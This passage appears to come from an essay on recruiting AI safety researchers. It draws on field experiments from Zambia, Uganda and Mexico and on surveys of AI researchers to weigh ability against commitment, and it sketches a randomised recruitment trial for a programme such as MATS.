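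*Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in Zambia that varied the advertised benefits of a job without mentioning pay. The researchers worked with the health ministry in 2010, when it was recruiting two health workers for each of 167 rural communities. In half of the 48 participating districts, posters advertised contact with medical experts and a path to jobs such as nursing. In the other half, they advertised the skills to help family and neighbours and the respect of the community.

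The career posters attracted applicants with slightly better school exam results (24.8 against 23.3 points). More of them hoped for a higher-ranking health job (25% against 19%). Their average prosocial motivation score was lower (2.34 against 2.51), but this difference could easily be due to chance.

### Who gets the job

Employers choose among applicants, so the people they hire may differ from the average applicant. In Zambia, a five-person panel in each community chose two people from nine or ten interviewees. An ordinary candidate had a 9% chance of selection. Ranking in the top three on exam results raised that chance by 15 to 19 percentage points, while ranking in the top three on prosocial motivation raised it by only 3 to 7.

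Even so, the people the panels chose had the same average motivation score, 2.55, whichever poster had attracted them, and those who had seen the career posters still had better exam results. When Ashraf and colleagues simulated choosing applicants at random, the career group typically scored 2.46 for motivation and the service group 2.54. Choosing mainly for ability therefore removed a small difference in motivation. Ashraf and colleagues think this happened because the most able applicants were equally prosocial in both groups and only the weaker ones differed. The averages fit that explanation, but the estimates for applicants of different ability are too imprecise to confirm it.

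BRAC had much less choice. One of its officers appointed one woman from an average of two or three applicants, so any effect the leaflet had on the applicant pool also affected who got the job. A small charity with three applicants can't correct for a badly aimed advertisement the way a safety programme with many applicants can. MATS made offers to about one applicant in eighteen in 2026, so in this respect it is more like the Zambian panels.

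A large pool of applicants helps only if the people choosing can recognise ability. The Zambian panels had national exam results. MATS had much more detailed applications, but these poorly predicted mentors' later ratings (section 7). In Zambia, too, the traits that Ashraf and colleagues could measure accounted for only 44% of the difference in performance between the two groups of recruits.

### How the recruits performed

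In the Mexican trial, higher pay raised the share of people who accepted a job offer from 43% to 58%. It also made people more willing to work far from home or in very poor places. The trial didn't follow people after they started the job.

In Zambia, Ashraf and colleagues wanted to know whether the career posters had attracted better workers, not just whether the prospect of promotion makes people work harder. All the recruits therefore trained together for a year and learned about the same career prospects. To check that this had evened out their expectations, the team gave each recruit 50 beans to divide among cards naming the benefits of the job. At the start, people recruited through the career posters put 16% of their beans on a good career, compared with 12% for the others. Nearly two years later, the shares were 16% and 15%.

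Over their first 18 months of work, the career recruits made 29% more household visits, or 94 more than the others' average of 319. The gap was about as large in the last six months as in the first. Recruits reported their visits by text message, and these reports agreed fairly well with ministry records and a survey of households. Both groups worked similar hours, so the career recruits seem to have been better organised. Births at health centres rose by 30% relative to the other districts, and about 16% of young children were underweight instead of 21%. The underweight result is less certain than the number of visits, since a difference that large would arise by luck about 6% to 11% of the time, depending on the statistical method.

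In Uganda, the women who had seen the lowest pay figure carried out more checks on mothers before and after birth, and stayed longer. J-PAL reports that promoters who had seen the highest figure were about 14 percentage points more likely to have left after two years, or roughly one in three compared with one in five. BRAC has since changed its recruitment to emphasise volunteering and play down the money.

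But these women may have left because they had read about earnings of up to 200,000 shillings and then made much less, which is a good reason to leave however much they cared about health. Ashraf and colleagues attribute the 14-point difference to disappointed expectations about earnings. If they are right, this part of the Ugandan result is a warning against overselling a job, and is weaker evidence that money attracts the wrong people. Such disappointment can't explain the lower donations or the change in which women applied, because both came before anyone had started work.

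### When able applicants are also committed

Ashraf and colleagues explain their findings with a model in which very able people who apply for a modest public job must be turning down something better, so they probably care about the work. Leaving out effort, the cost of applying and the chance of rejection, someone applies if

pay + s × B > outside pay

Here s is how much the person cares about the good the job does, from 0 to 1, and B is what that good is worth to someone who cares fully. Outside pay is what the person could earn elsewhere, which rises with ability.

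Suppose a safety nonprofit pays $150,000 and B is $400,000 (both numbers are invented). Someone who could earn only $150,000 elsewhere will apply even if they hardly care about safety. Someone who could earn $350,000 applies only if s is above 0.5, and nobody who could earn more than $550,000 applies. The most able applicants are therefore the most committed, even if ability and commitment are unrelated in the general population.

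If the nonprofit raises its pay to $250,000, someone who could earn $350,000 elsewhere needs an s of only 0.25, so applicants at that level of ability are less committed on average. But the nonprofit can also attract people who could earn up to $650,000, and those near that limit still need an s close to 1. An employer that hires only the most able applicants therefore gains ability without losing commitment, while one that can't recognise ability may well end up with less committed staff.

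This reasoning fails for a frontier company. If safety staff there earn as much as capability researchers, as Kidd says, a careerist will apply as readily as someone who cares deeply about safety. Ashraf and colleagues acknowledge that their result holds only if able people would earn less in the job than elsewhere. The Zambian trial therefore gives nonprofits some reason to offer better pay and careers, but frontier companies can't infer from it that their most able safety applicants are committed.

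Even at a nonprofit, applicants may be thinking about their next job, which is also why MATS's low pay is a weak filter. In Zambia, promotion led to other jobs in the same health service, and by 2019 only 5 of the original 307 recruits had applied for the training those jobs required. An ambitious safety researcher's next job, by contrast, could be in capability research.

In the Zambian model, a more able worker always improves community health more, whatever their motives. But an exceptionally able AI researcher who stops caring about safety can do more harm than a mediocre one. A safety group therefore has more reason than a health ministry to give up some ability in return for commitment.

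Ability and commitment may also be related among AI researchers. Finan and colleagues note that whether pay drives out motivation depends on how motivation relates to ability in the wider population, which nobody has documented systematically. If the most capable AI researchers tend to be those most excited by building powerful systems, a safety group faces a harder choice than the Zambian panels did.

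### Honesty and restraint

Truth-seeking and restraint are harder to measure than health workers' visits, the performance measure used in the Zambian trial. A researcher who abandons a promising but unsafe design may have less to show for the year than a colleague who carries on. A laboratory that judged its recruits by papers or experiments could easily rank the wrong person first.

Some of the research that Finan and colleagues review comes closer to measuring honesty. In Punjab, Pakistan, clinic doctors who scored higher on the public-service questionnaire were much less likely to skip work or falsify health reports. The questionnaire therefore seems to measure something real, even if applicants can guess the best answers. But motivation was not randomly assigned, and motivated people tend to have other good qualities that could explain the difference.

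In another study, students in India who cheated in a dice game were more interested in government jobs. A safety group could use a similar game to see how honestly applicants behave, though the test would stop working once applicants had heard of it.

In survey data from 52 countries, public-sector workers generally care more about the work itself than private-sector workers do, but this pattern disappears in very corrupt countries. An institution's reputation may therefore affect who joins it, as the argument about founder effects requires. But highly motivated people may also join corrupt institutions and then leave or lose heart.

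Changing how people are monitored and rewarded after they are hired may work better than changing who applies. In *Effects of economic and social incentives on bureaucratic quality*, Voors, Humphreys and colleagues tested recruitment, community monitoring and financial incentives among agricultural extension workers in Sierra Leone. They found that monitoring and incentives mattered, but had "no good news" on recruitment. In AI, the nearest equivalent to community monitoring is outside review, such as METR's. Financial incentives at a frontier company mostly reward building more capable models, so careful hiring may achieve little there unless somebody outside the company checks the work.

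### Persuading AI researchers

A few studies have tested messages on AI researchers, but none measured whether anyone changed jobs. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field randomly gave AI experts one of four readings. Three were warnings: an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an older essay by Bill Joy about dangerous technologies, and a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Before and after reading, participants rated nine statements, including one about whether people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly.

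Their concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the warnings had about the same effect as the magazine article. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text, so the study could have detected only a large change. There was also limited room for a large change, since 77% had agreed beforehand that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that a good essay is enough to win over an AI expert. Nanda's route into the field (section 2) involved much more than reading.

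In an earlier pilot, *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?*, Vael Gates and a colleague asked 28 machine-learning researchers how much they liked and agreed with several introductions to AI safety, and how informative they found them. They report that the researchers preferred technical pieces by other machine-learning researchers and gave the lowest ratings to two pieces, by Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, that are popular among effective altruists. Commenters pointed out that liking a text is different from being persuaded by it. The favourite, a series of posts by Jacob Steinhardt, hardly mentioned alignment, so an article on an unrelated subject might have been rated highest. One commenter suggested showing people the same texts under different authors' names to find out how much the authors' status affected the ratings.

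In the comments, one person suggested starting with uncontroversial ideas and letting readers work out the implications. Another was alarmed by the idea of choosing arguments because they convince people rather than because they are true. If a field wants to recruit truth-seekers but tests its messages only by how many people they win over, it may end up recruiting the people who are easiest to persuade.

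*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports a larger experiment, in which 525 AI researchers imagined working at a technology company and believing that its largest model had experiences of its own. In the control group, 54% supported the project. Support fell to 22% in the version without safeguards, but was only 56% in the version with them. If real job choices follow the same pattern, a company would put researchers off by visibly lacking precautions but attract few by advertising them. That would weaken Amodei's claim that responsible practices bring people to Anthropic. But the experiment was about a model with experiences, not catastrophic risk, and the researchers had nothing at stake in supporting or opposing an imaginary project.

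### A trial that the field could run

The Zambian design would suit a training programme such as MATS. The programme could send an advertisement stressing careers to half of a list of universities and one stressing the danger from AI to the other half. It would then select applicants from both groups by the same criteria, treat the recruits alike, and follow them for several years.

Section 3's model assumed that 86% of selective recruits and 59% of open recruits are still at work after five years. If two advertisements produced a difference that large, a trial with about 40 recruits in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting it. If they produced half that difference, which is more realistic because each would attract a mixture of people, the trial would need about 170 in each group for the same chance, or nearly three cohorts of the size MATS admitted in 2026. Randomising by university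 would require even more recruits, because students at the same university tend to resemble each other.

To test truth-seeking, the programme could ask recruits at the start of a project what result would make them abandon it, and later check whether they did so when that result appeared. With their consent, it could also plant errors that favour their hypotheses in some of their data, and record who finds and reports them. These tests would give results within months, whereas five-year retention figures from a trial that started now would arrive at the end of 2031. On Ord's estimate, transformative AI has about a one in five chance of arriving before then.
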